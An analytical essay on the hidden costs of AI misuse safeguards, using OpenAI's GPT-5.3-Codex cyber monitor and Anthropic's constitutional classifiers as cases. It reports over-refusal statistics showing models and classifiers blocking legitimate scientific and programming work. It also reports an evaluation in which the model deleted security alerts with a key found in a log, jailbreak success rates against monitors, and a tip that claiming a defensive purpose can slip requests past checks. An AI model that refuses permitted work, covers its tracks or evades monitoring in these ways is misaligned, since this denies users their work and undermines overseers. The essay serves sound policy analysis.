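# The hidden costs of supposedly cheap AI misuse safeguards

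## What misuse safeguards are, and why their cost matters

A misuse safeguard is a measure that stops or deters people from using an AI model to cause serious harm, such as making a biological weapon or attacking a hospital's computers. Companies that sell access to powerful models, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, rely on three kinds in particular. A safety classifier is a separate, usually smaller AI system that scans requests and answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Usage monitoring means storing and analysing users' requests and the model's answers to find patterns of misuse. An identity check requires users to prove their identity, employer or nationality.

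The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), a catalogue from an industry body of AI developers, also covers other precautions, including removing dangerous material from training data and screening orders for synthetic DNA. Classifiers, monitoring and identity checks stand out because they affect ordinary users every day, nearly all of whom mean no harm.

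The cost of safeguards matters in the dispute over how much evidence of danger should be needed to require them. Tests cannot settle whether a model would help someone build a weapon. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) acknowledges that the company's assessments rest on hard-to-test assumptions and cannot definitively predict misuse. Someone still has to decide whether the model needs safeguards. Weak evidence of danger seems enough to require them if they cost next to nothing, but it may not be if they cost a good deal.

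### One request, from login to answer

Suppose a virologist at a small vaccine company wants to ask a model how to grow a virus more efficiently in cultured cells. Her question is dual-use, meaning useful for both beneficial and harmful purposes. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) points out that makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen their vaccine protects against. The same methods can be used to engineer and produce dangerous viruses, according to SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*.

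When she logs in, she may first have to pass an identity check. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* tells users who get a verification prompt to have a physical government photo ID ready, and a phone for a live selfie. Anyone verifying for an organisation must also supply its legal name, address and registration number. Anthropic does not accept student cards or employee badges. Providers can also block people by location, by checking their internet addresses against lists of sanctioned countries. If her company has already passed a deeper vetting, it may belong to a trusted access programme, which gives vetted users a model with fewer restrictions. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes one version, which exempts vetted organisations from certain classifier actions but continues to monitor their use.

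If she has no such access, a classifier checks her question when she sends it. To build its classifiers, Anthropic first sorted uses of its models into those that are prohibited, those that could be permissible but bear on weapons, and those that are clearly permissible. It then generated artificial requests and answers of each kind and trained language models on them to block harmful exchanges and allow permitted ones. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the check covers everything the main model reads. A methods paper that she attaches can therefore set it off even if her own words would not.

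A trained classifier of this type estimates the probability that content is harmful, and the developer chooses the threshold at which to block it. A low threshold blocks many harmless requests, while a high one lets more harmful requests through. No threshold resolves the virologist's case, because a weapon maker could send her question word for word, and the text does not show who is asking or why. For this reason, *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes combining two safeguards. A classifier assigns the generated content to a risk category, and the system then checks whether the user holds the verification that category requires. The title is optimistic, because people can pass identity checks with stolen identities, as the Frontier Model Forum notes.

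If the question gets past the classifier, the main model may still decline, since developers also train models to refuse. For dual-use requests such as virology experiments, OpenAI said its default was to give the general public a high-level explanation and withhold the detail a novice would need. Refusal of legitimate requests, whether by the model or by a classifier, is called over-refusal. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) counts both kinds together because the distinction does not matter to the user. In its tests, an undefended model refused 8 of 100 harmless prompts. Adding an instruction that primed the model to refuse, without any filter, raised the figure to 39, compared with 26 for a separate guard model.

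A classifier also checks the answer while the model writes it and can cut it off partway. Instead of refusing a blocked request, the provider can pass it to a less capable model, called a fallback. Anthropic notifies the user of the switch and labels the reply with the model that wrote it. The virologist then gets a weaker model's answer on the subject where she wanted the stronger one. She may also have to pay for the blocked request, because Anthropic bills for requests that its biology classifiers stop before any output. Anthropic says it does this to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards.

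Usage monitoring examines stored requests and answers after the user has received a reply. It is partly meant to catch jailbreaks, which are prompts that make a model's safeguards fail. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one will work, a pattern visible only when the requests are viewed together. Weapon-making would probably leave a long trail as well. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, reports that OpenAI and outside experts expected creating a biological weapon to take weeks or months of sustained interaction with AI systems. Monitoring software does not have to keep pace with a conversation, so it can use more computing power than a real-time classifier and judge better, but it cannot stop the answer it examines. A flag may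 lead to human review, a suspended account and, in egregious cases at OpenAI, a report to law enforcement. Some business customers have avoided this storage through zero data retention, a contract term under which the provider does not store their requests and answers.

### Designation and its errors

How many of these obstacles the virologist meets depends on an earlier decision, called a designation, by a developer or government to treat the model as having a dangerous capability. A designation brings safeguards into force. Developers use different terms for it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines capability levels called High and Critical, and OpenAI commits not to deploy a model that reaches High until the company has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. Anthropic's *Covered Models* is a public list of models to which the company applies extra rules on data storage and access.

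A developer or government makes a precautionary designation when tests have not shown that a model has a dangerous capability but cannot rule it out. The designation can be provisional: Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 protections* left the company free to lift the safeguards if later tests ruled the capability out.

The terms "false positive" and "false negative" can apply to either requests or models. For requests, a false positive is a harmless request that a safeguard blocks, like the virologist's, and a false negative is a harmful request that gets through. For models, a false positive is a harmless model that a developer or government designates, and a false negative is a dangerous model that nobody designates.

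Mistakenly designating a harmless model as dangerous can multiply the harm from over-refusal. When a model is dangerous, over-refusal at least comes with some protection, but every block on a harmless model is a loss. Even stopping a would-be attacker gains little, because the model could not have helped him much. One mistaken designation can therefore cause a very large number of pointless refusals, and no single refusal would reveal the mistake.

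### The argument from cheapness

According to the argument examined here, the less a safeguard on an AI model costs, the weaker the evidence needed to require it. The evidence threshold is how probable it must be that a model is dangerous before designating it for safeguards is justified. This threshold falls as the harm that safeguards would prevent grows, and rises with their cost. An attack with a biological weapon could be catastrophic, and a classifier uses only a little computing power. On this argument, the threshold is therefore low, and a developer who cannot rule out the danger should designate the model.

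Environmental law uses similar reasoning. Principle 15 of the 1992 Rio Declaration, which *Precautionary principle decision making under uncertainty* (2019) quotes, holds that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures". The principle therefore doesn't justify measures regardless of cost. The Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle* (2002) accepts such weak versions as sensible but criticizes a strong one, under which governments must regulate a possible risk even if the evidence is speculative and the economic costs are high. The argument for AI safeguards resembles the weak version only if the safeguards are as cheap as it assumes.

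The argument also assumes that the safeguards work, since a measure that prevents almost no harm is not worth even a small burden. And it depends on an honest count of the burdens. When the European Environment Agency proposed its own working definition of the precautionary principle, it criticized other definitions for taking too narrow a view of the pros and cons of acting or not acting. It would be similarly narrow to count the computing the classifier uses but not the week the virologist loses.

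### What counts as a cost

The developer's costs are the easiest to see. They include compute overhead, which is the extra computing a safeguard needs, measured as a percentage of what the model uses without it. Anthropic expected its classifiers to add only "moderate" overhead. Developers also pay the people who build classifiers, review flagged conversations and vet applicants for trusted access.

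Safeguards disrupt users' work. The virologist may get no answer or a poorer one, or spend an afternoon rewording her question, and a classifier adds some delay even to the replies it lets through. The Frontier Model Forum also lists an experimental technique that secretly slows or degrades answers to users flagged as suspicious. A researcher flagged by mistake could act on bad information without knowing the answers had been degraded.

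Usage monitoring and identity checks both reduce users' privacy. Stored requests may contain a company's unpublished results or trade secrets, and identity checks require users to hand over a passport and a picture of their face. This can be a problem even if nobody misuses the data, because some organisations have legal or contractual duties that make it hard to let an outside firm hold their data at all.

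Identity checks exclude people who cannot pass them or have good reason to stay anonymous. *Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) proposes that research institutions vouch for users of biological AI tools, because content filters alone cannot reliably recognise new biological threats. This would suit a virologist at a university, but an independent researcher would first have to find an institution willing to vouch for her. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is likewise for select institutions that have service agreements with the company.

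Blocking or delaying legitimate work also harms third parties who would have benefited from it. If the virologist's project slips by a month, patients may wait a month longer for the vaccine. If a security researcher gets no help, a flaw may stay in software that thousands of people use. The people affected need not be customers of the AI company, and they will probably never learn that a classifier contributed to their loss.

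A safeguard's cost is hidden when it does not appear in the developer's accounts. Those accounts include computing, wages and cancelled subscriptions, but not the afternoon a user loses to a safeguard, or the loss when a researcher reads the entry requirements and never applies. A hidden cost can still be publicly known. OpenAI, for example, acknowledges that its standard safeguards can create high friction for some researchers with beneficial aims. Even a developer that acknowledges the cost may not know its size, because counting how often its classifiers block something does not show what the missing answers would have been worth.

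*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) faces the same difficulty with a different measure, identity-bound waiting times meant to keep human review substantive. It says the measure should be adopted only if the expected harm avoided exceeds the operating cost plus the total cost of friction, including applicants' time. It does not claim that any field meets this condition, because nobody has estimated either the harm avoided or the costs. It adds that some of the costs are "diffuse and unrecorded" and fall disproportionately on disadvantaged people.

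Reducing one cost can also increase another or make it harder to see. Anthropic uses monitoring to measure how often its classifiers block harmless requests, so zero data retention gives a customer more privacy but means Anthropic can no longer see that customer's false positives. Trusted access lets a vetted virologist resume her work if she provides documents and accepts continued monitoring, but it doesn't help her unvetted colleague.

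### Compared with what

The size of each of these costs depends on what would have happened otherwise. If the alternative is a release without the safeguard, the virologist's whole loss counts. Clifford, in *Preventing AI Misuse*, an overview from the period of OpenAI's GPT-4, thought that some safeguards of the time might not be worth their cost to users. If the alternative is a narrower safeguard, the cost includes only the harmless requests that the broad version blocks and the narrow one would allow. If the alternative is a delayed release, the cost may disappear. A virologist who gets a fallback answer in June is no worse off than one who has to wait until September for the new model, and users in other fields get the model three months earlier. Anthropic has defended broad blocking in biology by saying that the alternative was to hold the model back for weeks or months.

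The same classifier can thus seem to impose a large burden or none, depending on the baseline. Delay is a fair baseline only if the developer would have waited. That is plausible, since OpenAI says its rules can mean delaying a release, limiting who can use a model or turning features off. Still, a developer that compares its safeguards only with delay has skipped the less burdensome options. The 1998 Wingspread statement, another classic formulation of precaution, guards against this by requiring an examination of the full range of alternatives, including no action, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*.

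Assessing the argument from cheapness first requires comparing the safeguard with no additional safeguard, because that is what a model gets if nobody designates it. The safeguard should also be compared with the narrower one. If the narrower one would prevent nearly as much harm, the broader safeguard's extra refusals are a reason to block less broadly, and designating the model on weak evidence may still be justified.

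## GPT-5.3-Codex: safeguards switched on without proof of danger

On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes software and can work on a computer for long stretches without help. It was the first model the company designated High in cybersecurity. OpenAI wrote in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report released with it, that it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. The company switched on the safeguards because it could not rule the possibility out. A week later, a paying customer found in their logs that an older model was answering their requests.

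### What the tests found

OpenAI defines a model as High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations. The model could do this by automating whole attacks against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of software flaws that matter in real operations. OpenAI studied past incidents in which attackers had done severe harm by either route, and found that all of them required three skills: discovering advanced exploits (ways to turn a software flaw into a break-in), carrying out an attack from beginning to end, and doing this consistently. Consistency matters because an attacker who often fails cannot scale up and is more likely to get caught.

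OpenAI used one test for each skill. For discovery it used capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the model has to break into a deliberately vulnerable program and retrieve a hidden string of text. OpenAI chose challenges of professional difficulty and gave the model many attempts at each. GPT-5.3-Codex did about as well as its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex. (The launch announcement, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026), lists 77.6% against 67.4% on capture-the-flag challenges, so the two documents probably score them differently.)

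OpenAI tested consistency with CVE-Bench, a public set of real flaws in web applications. It ran 34 of the 40 challenges three times each, without describing the flaw to the model or showing it the application's source code. GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in 90% of attempts and GPT-5.2-Codex in 87%.

GPT-5.3-Codex's clear improvement was on Cyber Range, OpenAI's own test of complete attacks in simulated computer networks. It passed 12 of 15 scenarios, compared with 8 for GPT-5.2-Codex, where a pass meant succeeding at least once in 16 trials. To pass one of them, it had to notice that an internal server was running a modified program, find a copy, work out from the compiled code how it worked, and use that knowledge to take over the server. Earlier models had managed this only when OpenAI gave them the memory addresses they needed. In another scenario, the model set off too many alarms, then found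 a key in a log file and used it to delete the alerts. After OpenAI closed this unintended route, the model failed the scenario.

All three tests are easier than the attacks they stand in for. Capture-the-flag challenges follow scripted paths. CVE-Bench covers only web applications, and OpenAI considers flaws in operating systems more broadly useful to attackers. Cyber Range has no defenders to notice and interrupt an intruder, and its networks lack the clutter of ones that people have used for years. A model that could attack hardened targets ought to pass all three tests, so failing any of them is good evidence that a model is not High. But a model can pass all three and still be unable to attack a hardened target, which is why OpenAI calls excelling on the tests necessary but not sufficient.

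Evidence from outside OpenAI was mixed. Irregular, a security firm that tested the model for the company, ran it on CyScenarioBench, which requires planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks under realistic constraints. The model solved none of the challenges. But the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation used the model to find previously unknown bugs in real software, and observed it still making progress after tens of hours of analysis. These results justify suspicion but fall well short of showing that the model could automate serious attacks.

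### "Cannot rule out" as a standard of evidence

If a model fails any of OpenAI's tests, the company can conclude that it is not High, as it did with GPT-5.2-Codex in December 2025. If the model passes them all, OpenAI treats it as High until evidence shows otherwise.

One advantage of this standard is that safeguards are in place while a developer is still determining whether a model is dangerous. Anthropic observed in 2025 that this takes longer the closer a model comes to a dangerous threshold, so a developer that waited for proof would leave models unprotected when they were most likely to be dangerous. In *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, a blog review of the release, thezvi praised OpenAI on these grounds, arguing that a model should be treated as High unless you know it isn't.

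OpenAI's "cannot rule out" standard does not specify a probability. OpenAI did not say how likely it thought GPT-5.3-Codex was to have High capability, and it would have given the model the same designation at a 10% chance as at a 90% chance. This makes it hard to tell how much evidence OpenAI required. The threshold may have been very low, or it may have been fairly high and the model happened to clear it.

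The standard also becomes easier to trigger as models improve, because more of them will pass any fixed set of tests, whether or not they can do the harder tasks the tests stand in for. Once a model passes, only a harder test can rule out the danger. CyScenarioBench looks like a candidate, but OpenAI kept the designation after reporting that the model failed it completely. That may have been right, since failing one firm's scenarios does not show that a model is harmless. Still, a developer that wants to be able to reverse its precautionary designations needs to say what result would lead it to do so.

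OpenAI soon judged that its models had the capability it was preparing for. *Cybersecurity checks*, a later OpenAI page for developers, classifies GPT-5.6 Cyber as High and GPT-6 Cyber as Critical, the level above. But these classifications don't settle whether the designation of GPT-5.3-Codex was correct, since it might have been a harmless model that OpenAI designated a few months too early.

There was also a dispute over whether OpenAI applied its own standard evenly. Its framework appeared to require safeguards against a model's own misbehaviour whenever the company used a High-cybersecurity model internally. OpenAI said the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously over long periods. It acknowledged that it had no robust test for such autonomy. thezvi rejected the claim of ambiguity and argued that a company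 that cannot rule out this autonomy should assume it, as OpenAI had done for cybersecurity. Although the dispute is about internal use, it shows that a developer chooses when being unable to rule out a capability is enough to require safeguards. OpenAI treated it as enough for safeguards that affected users, but relied on proxy tests for those that would have affected its own staff.

### What the designation switched on

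The safeguards sort cybersecurity work into categories. Low-risk dual-use requests have a legitimate or educational purpose but could plausibly help an attacker. High-risk dual-use requests include complex exploitation, automated vulnerability searches, and large-scale scanning. Harmful actions include producing working malware and stealing data from someone else's system. OpenAI trained the model to help fully with low-risk requests, withhold the riskiest details for high-risk ones, and refuse harmful actions.

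A two-stage monitor then checks the conversation. A fast classifier decides whether the content is related to cybersecurity, and OpenAI set its threshold to catch at least 90% of such content. Whatever it catches goes to a slower model that reasons about the content and categorizes it. According to *Cyber Safety*, OpenAI's guide for users of its coding tools, the system can reroute high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI considers less capable in cybersecurity.

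OpenAI tuned the monitor to miss as little as possible and accepted that it would sometimes stop low-risk work. On a test set labelled by cybersecurity experts, the slower model caught 77.8% of the high-risk or harmful prompts, but only 37.1% of the prompts it flagged belonged in those categories. It caught 88.8% of the main model's high-risk or harmful answers, but only 24.1% of the answers it flagged were correctly flagged, and the rest were low-risk.

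These error rates come from a test set that OpenAI filled with hard examples, including borderline cases and jailbreaks that an earlier version of the monitor had missed, so they don't apply to everyday use. Ordinary requests should be easier to classify, but dangerous requests are also much rarer in ordinary traffic, which raises the share of flags that are wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 request in 1,000 is dangerous, and that a monitor catches 80% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. Out of 100,000 requests, it would flag 80 dangerous ones and 999 harmless ones, so only about 7% of its flags would be right.

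A flag that counts as correct in OpenAI's test may still affect a harmless user. Companies hire penetration testers to attack their systems and find weak points before criminals do. These testers routinely make high-risk dual-use requests, which the monitor is designed to flag. If the system then withholds the model, a tester loses as much as a programmer flagged by mistake. Precision figures therefore understate how many harmless requests the safeguard affects.

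OpenAI adds up each account's flags over time in a system of strikes, and it may warn the user, cut off the account's access to the model's advanced capabilities, or ban the account. At launch, much of this enforcement applied to the whole account, so a user who triggered the checks could lose GPT-5.3-Codex for unrelated work too. To get it back, the user had to verify their identity through OpenAI's trusted access programme. In *Cannot use GPT-5.3-Codex on Codex Cloud*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a customer complained that this meant handing over a government ID and a selfie video on top of paying $2,400 a year.

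Testers could still get past the safeguards. OpenAI paid outside testers to attack the slower monitor, and in 1,375 hours they found six jailbreaks that worked on all six of the prohibited requests they had been given. The UK's AI Security Institute needed only about ten hours to write a jailbreak that fit in a single message. That jailbreak succeeded on 78% of a set of prohibited requests when allowed up to 200 attempts at each. OpenAI answered that a successful attacker would still face detection and a ban. This is a reasonable point about an attacker who needs access for weeks, but it is less reassuring about one who needs only an afternoon.

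The value of rerouting also depends on how much weaker the fallback model is. Of the 11 Cyber Range scenarios that OpenAI ran on both models, GPT-5.3-Codex passed ten, and GPT-5.2-thinking, a version of the fallback model, passed seven. But GPT-5.2-thinking did at least as well as the newer model on Irregular's challenges. It averaged 100% on simulated network attacks, against 86% for GPT-5.3-Codex, and 80% on vulnerability research, against 72%. Irregular ran the two models with different supporting software, so the comparison is rough. If it is close to right, though, an attacker who is rerouted to the older model loses little capability.

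OpenAI also recognised that false positives can reduce security. Each wrongly flagged conversation gives automated systems and human reviewers more to search through, which can delay the discovery of a real attacker. Blocking too much can therefore make the safeguard less effective, as well as harming the people it wrongly blocks.

### What users ran into

OpenAI expected the measures to affect "a very small portion of traffic," but its guide gives no measured share of either traffic or users. The share of users affected can be much larger than the share of traffic. If every request independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false flag, a programmer who sent 1,000 requests would have a 63% chance of getting at least one. Coding agents send requests in quick succession, so heavy users would soon send that many.

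Users reported problems almost immediately. In *Ask HN* (2026), a post on the programmers' forum Hacker News, a subscriber to a paid OpenAI plan described working with GPT-5.3-Codex until, one afternoon, it became much slower and felt different. The user turned on detailed logging, and an entry from February 12 listed GPT-5.2 as the model that had produced the reply. The same user later wrote that the problem had come back even after they had verified their identity. Others who discussed the flags online attributed some of them to a bug, since fixed, that had mistakenly marked accounts for cyber abuse. OpenAI's guide doesn't mention a bug, but it says that automated detection may occasionally flag legitimate work, or work unrelated to cybersecurity, and asks users to report such cases. A mistaken flag disrupts a programmer's work in much the same way whether or not a bug caused it, so the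 harm from bugs is part of the safeguard's burden on users.

The rerouting was easy to miss because OpenAI began it before all of its software could display a notice. When the company wrote its guide, only a test version of its command-line tool displayed one, and OpenAI promised to add notices to its other products within days. A reply apparently from OpenAI staff, quoted in the forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, also described the notices as planned. Until they arrived, users could blame the weaker answers on the new model, heavy demand or their own instructions, and some presumably never learned of the switch.

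Complaints continued after the first weeks. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026), a developer's guide to the problem from the end of April, cites reports of false flags on a machine-learning competition entry and on routine work on a program's user interface. An OpenAI collaborator replied to the user-interface report, saying it would help the company tune its classifier. Vaughan writes that there were dozens of such reports but links to only four, and people who were flagged correctly have good reason to deny it. The reports show that the classifier flagged ordinary programming, but not how often.

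Vaughan's advice to programmers hints at drawbacks that such reports leave out. He suggests stating a request's defensive purpose at the start and choosing a smaller model that is less likely to set off the checks. Programmers who switch to a smaller model get worse help without triggering a flag. Attackers can also claim a defensive purpose, so if this works, it weakens the safeguard. According to Vaughan, by the time he was writing, flagged requests to newer models such as GPT-5.5 were also going to GPT-5.2. If the fallback stays the same while the main model improves, each false positive causes a larger drop in the quality of help.

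Goldman (2026), in *OpenAI's new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities*, reported for Fortune that OpenAI was holding back full access through its programming interface, which would let customers automate the model at scale. Paying ChatGPT users could use the model from the first day, but businesses that wanted to build it into their own products had to wait.

### An earlier case, and the role of cost in both

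Anthropic took this approach before OpenAI did. In May 2025, it released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, a set of stricter measures against misuse and model theft. Anthropic intended them for models that could significantly help people with a basic technical education make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but it had not determined that Claude Opus 4 could do this. The model had clearly outperformed its predecessor on related tests, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from anything they had tried before. Anthropic's policy already required the stricter protections for any model that the company had not yet shown to be sufficiently far below that capability threshold.

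Anthropic said it acted early to have the protections ready before it needed them and to start refining them. Neither reason depends on the safeguards being a small burden. Even a mistaken designation can help with the second, however, because the developer gets practice at running its safeguards when the model is harmless too. Users bear some of the burden of that practice through false positives, and the practice presumably becomes less valuable with each further model.

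The company discussed the burden on users when describing its classifiers, but did not give it as a reason for its decision. It called false positives inevitable, said it had reduced them significantly since the research stage, and expected them to affect only a narrow range of traffic. The classifiers initially covered only biological weapons, which few customers bring up. OpenAI's monitor covered cybersecurity, which is much closer to its customers' daily work, since people who write software routinely deal with passwords, networks and security flaws. Applying the same standard of evidence can therefore burden users considerably more in cybersecurity than in biology.

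OpenAI justified the designation by citing the model's test results and its own inability to rule out High capability. It did not argue that the safeguards would place little burden on users either, and when it mentioned that burden, it mostly conceded it. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) acknowledges that restrictions of this kind have "created friction for good-faith work", and the company offered $10 million in credits to people using its models for defence. Both companies may have found it easier to act on weak evidence because they expected few users to notice. It is hard to imagine either of them doing so with a safeguard that blocked half its customers. This is an inference about their motives, which neither company stated.

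The burden on users did influence OpenAI's plans. The company recognised that trusted access would not suit everyone, and said it would move in most cases from checking whole accounts to checking single requests. A programmer flagged by mistake would then lose one good answer rather than the use of the model, and OpenAI could make that change without revisiting whether GPT-5.3-Codex was dangerous.

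## Anthropic's classifiers: what they cost in computing, delay and refusals

The best evidence that a misuse safeguard can impose little burden comes from Anthropic, whose researchers published two generations of classifiers that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the first in January 2025 and the second a year later. Between the two, the compute overhead fell from about 24% to about 1%. But computing is probably the easiest of a safeguard's burdens to reduce through engineering, and the tiny refusal rate that Anthropic published alongside the lower overhead is an average over all users, most of whom never ask about pathogens or nerve agents.

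### The first generation

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a safeguard that adds two classifiers to the main model. The input classifier reads the user's request. The output classifier estimates, after every token (a word or piece of a word) of the answer, how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. The "constitution" is a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden subjects, used to generate the training examples.

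The prototype resisted attack well but was unusable, because it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. For the improved version, the researchers expanded the list of permitted subjects and reset the thresholds. The improved classifiers covered only chemical weapons and were built from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model than the one they guarded, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's summary of the work, reports that 86% of 10,000 artificially generated jailbreaks succeeded against the unguarded model, compared with 4.4% against the guarded one.

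In return, the model needed 23.7% more computing, and the share of its traffic that it refused rose by 0.38 percentage points. That increase was measured on a sample of 5,000 conversations, so it represents about 19 extra refusals, and Anthropic said it was not statistically significant.

The low refusal rate was also partly a design choice. Sharma and colleagues looked for the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks while keeping false positives under fixed limits, such as an increase of at most 0.5 points on one public set of conversations. This showed how much protection they could get within those limits, which depends on how much the classifier has to cover. When they applied the improved method to the prototype's broader list of weapons topics, the false-positive rate on Claude.ai was about 1.74%. They may not have measured the two rates in quite the same way, but the broader list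 seems to have led to several times as many refusals.

The researchers estimated the 23.7% figure by sampling 1,000 exchanges and applying Anthropic's price per token for each model. The average input was 19,323 tokens long and the average answer 607, so the input classifier processed about 97% of the tokens that went through the classifiers. Nearly all the overhead therefore came from running a second model on long inputs. The percentage depends heavily on the classifier's price relative to that of the model it guards, so the same classifier would add a larger percentage to the cost of a smaller model.

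### How the successor became cheaper

The output classifier in the original pair had one weakness, which was that it judged answers without seeing the questions. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced both classifiers with a single exchange classifier. It reads the request, then checks the answer in batches of tokens with the request still in its context. This more than halved the rate at which paid testers found serious jailbreaks. It also used 50% more computing than the old pair, because a model the size of Haiku now read the answers instead of a smaller one.

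To reduce the computing required, the researchers built a cascade, a two-stage arrangement like OpenAI's monitor for GPT-5.3-Codex. The first classifier uses about a third as much computing as the second and passes on roughly 10% of the traffic. Only the second can block anything, so users don't notice when the first flags harmless traffic, and it doesn't have to be very accurate. The resulting system used 5.4 times less computing than the exchange classifier. The updated version of the second classifier accounted for a factor of 3 by itself, largely because of more efficient software, which leaves a factor of about 1.8 for the cascade.

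The last step was a linear probe. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which the model uses for its next calculations and then discards. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

p = σ(w · a + b)

Here, a is the list of activations at a given token, w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training sets w and b so that p is high for harmful exchanges. A single odd token could raise p by accident, so the researchers averaged the scores over 16 tokens in training and use a similar running average in deployment.

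The probe adds almost no computation because it reuses what the main model has already computed. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with Google's open Gemma 3 models. A probe on the 27-billion-parameter version would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running the 4-billion-parameter version as a separate classifier would need about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

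In the final system, the probe watches every exchange and sends about 5.5% of them to an external classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. For those exchanges, the system combines the two scores, weighting the probe at 55% and the classifier at 45%. This reduced the computing needed by a further factor of about 8. The table gives the published figures for all four systems, with the computing used by the old pair set at 100.

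| System | Computing cost | Production traffic refused | Serious jailbreaks found per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old pair (input and output classifiers) | 100 | 0.073% | 0.0187 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 0.0089 |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% | 0.0088 |
| Probe with external classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 0.0051 |

The arithmetic is correct, since 150% divided by 5.4 is 27.8%, and dividing that by 8 gives 3.5%. If the old pair added 23.7% to the model's computing, the new system adds 3.5% of that, or about 0.8%. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the increase at roughly 1%.

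Both numbers are approximate. The 23.7% comes from the 2025 paper, whose classifiers and guarded model differed from those behind the first row of the table. Anthropic calculated its 1% for traffic on Claude Opus 4.0, but the trial ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is cheaper to run, so the overhead would be a larger percentage. Even a few percent would be a small overhead for a safeguard against mass-casualty weapons, so these uncertainties hardly affect the argument for using it because it is cheap.

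The savings don't seem to have weakened the protection. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system and found one serious jailbreak, which failed on at least one of the eight forbidden questions. A rate based on a single discovery is very uncertain, so the last column of the table supports the claim that the final system is no worse than the other three more strongly than the claim that it is the best.

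Google DeepMind has had similar success with probes in cybersecurity. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) estimate that guarding a model with a second one of comparable ability could double the cost of running it. Their probes cost over 10,000 times less than a language model used as a classifier. A cascade of a probe and the Gemini 2.5 Flash model made fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error were wide. Google now uses probes of this kind in Gemini. But the probe the researchers selected for further study missed 42% of attacks that another model had disguised as part of a story, while Flash missed 21%.

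### What the 0.05% measures

Anthropic described the new system's refusal rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original. The 87% figure uses the 0.38-point increase in refusals in the 2025 sample as its baseline. On production traffic, the original pair of classifiers refused only 0.073%, so the drop in practice was closer to a third. The cascade without a probe refused less than the final system.

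The 0.05% comes from a shadow deployment, a trial in which a new system analyses real traffic without deciding what users see. It ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. The system flagged, and would have refused, 0.05% of all production traffic, including any real weapon makers it caught. The company's summary calls this the refusal rate on harmless queries, but Cunningham and colleagues do not report how many of the flags were mistaken. The share of traffic that would have been refused by mistake could be anything up to 0.05%.

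The trial also covered a narrow set of weapons topics. The rate's denominator includes nearly everyone who asks Claude to fix a spreadsheet or plan a holiday, and these users have almost no chance of being flagged. The rate would have been very different for the much broader biology classifiers that Anthropic used on Claude Fable 5 in 2026.

A low average flag rate can hide a much higher rate for a small group. Suppose a service handles 10 million exchanges a day and its classifier flags 0.05% of them, or 5,000 (all numbers in this example are invented). Half of the flags fall on 1,000 specialists, such as virologists and toxicologists, who each send 20 exchanges a day. The classifier then flags 2,500 of their 20,000 exchanges, or 12.5%, compared with about 0.025% of everyone else's. It blocks each specialist two or three times every working day on average, yet the developer could truthfully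 report that it affects one exchange in 2,000.

Anthropic has not published figures that would show how close this is to reality, such as flag rates by profession or account. But tests of the first-generation classifiers suggest something similar. Sharma and colleagues ran them on 1,000 chemistry conversations from a public collection of chatbot logs. The classifiers blocked 3.4% of the conversations, on top of the 3.6% that the model itself refused. This increase in refusals was about nine times the one they had measured on general traffic.

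The classifiers wrongly blocked 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad exam with questions at school and college level, and 26% of those in GPQA, an exam at graduate level. The difference suggests that the classifiers made more mistakes as the chemistry became more advanced. The 26% is not an estimate of how often chemists are wrongly blocked, because most of what they ask a chatbot is not exam questions.

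The researchers blamed these mistakes on the classifiers' limited grasp of difficult chemistry, and found that larger classifiers generally made fewer of them for the same level of protection. So a developer can often spare experts some refusals by spending more on computing. The second generation uses less computing, which raises the concern that it refuses experts more often. Cunningham and colleagues found that its probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, and the probe has slightly more than half the weight in the final decision. The external classifier may correct most of those errors, but the team did not report how often the complete system refuses scientists.

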